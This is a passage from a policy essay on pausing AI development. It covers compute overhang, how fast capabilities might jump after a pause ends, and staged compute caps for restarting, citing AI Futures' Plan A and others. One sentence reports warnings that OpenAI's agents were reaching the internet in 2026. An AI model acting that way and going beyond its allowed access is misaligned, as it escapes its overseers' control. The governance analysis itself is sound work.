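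A fixed date creates a similar problem inside companies. As it approaches, staff have more reason to choose exempt projects that will be useful as soon as development resumes. Auditors should therefore look hardest at projects that start in the final months, and the regulator could require teams to finish existing work before they start anything that involves training.

### The jump when the pause ends

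The chips and findings that accumulate during a pause could make capabilities jump when it ends. AI Futures adds that companies could prepare training data in advance and that people would keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* examines AI Futures' Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China that would halt improvements in AI software from about 2030 while compute kept growing. Total compute would be about 100 times larger by 2033. AI Futures estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so a hundredfold increase would make it about 25 times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, progress that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. By 2040, after another hundredfold increase, it might take as little as a day.

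Even a short pause has some of this effect. If compute doubles every six months, it quadruples during a one-year pause, and by the same rule progress afterwards would be about 2.6 times as fast. A year's progress would then take less than five months. The pause would still have delayed the most capable systems, but people would have less time to react to each new one.

One reason the jump might be less serious is that progress may not catch up fully after a pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* notes that impressive new systems attract researchers to the field, and a pause interrupts this. That argument is weaker for a pause at the research-automation threshold, when AI can do the research itself and customers still pay for more chips.

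The other reason comes from Gan, who divides the danger into two parts. Some of it builds up every month that a capable model is in use. The rest comes with each gain in capability, whether the gain is fast or slow. After a pause, companies would pass through the dangerous levels of capability faster, spending fewer months at each, so an early pause could reduce the total danger even if nobody learned anything from it. This depends on the doubtful assumption that a fast gain in capability is no more dangerous than a slow one. OpenAI took weeks to act on warnings that its agents were reaching the internet in 2026, and if development had been running at 25 times the speed, several new models might have appeared in that time.

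The safest way to limit the jump is to end the pause in steps. Suppose a company used half its compute for capabilities research before a one-year pause, and its total compute quadrupled during the pause. To restart that research with the same amount of compute as before, it would need a cap of 12.5% of its new total. After a two-year pause with the same yearly growth, the cap would be about 3%. The regulator could raise the cap each time a new model passed its tests, and lower it again if one failed.

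Stored findings need a similar limit. If developers have kept exempt results out of frontier training for the whole pause, they shouldn't add them all to the first new model, because nobody could tell which method had caused a sudden gain or a new fault. They could start with the methods that improve safety and seem to affect capabilities least, test the result, and then add others a few at a time. Rivals may be unwilling to go this slowly, so the original agreement has to include the schedule. In Plan A, AI Futures proposed a harsher remedy for an international deal, under which each side could destroy the other's compute if the deal broke down.
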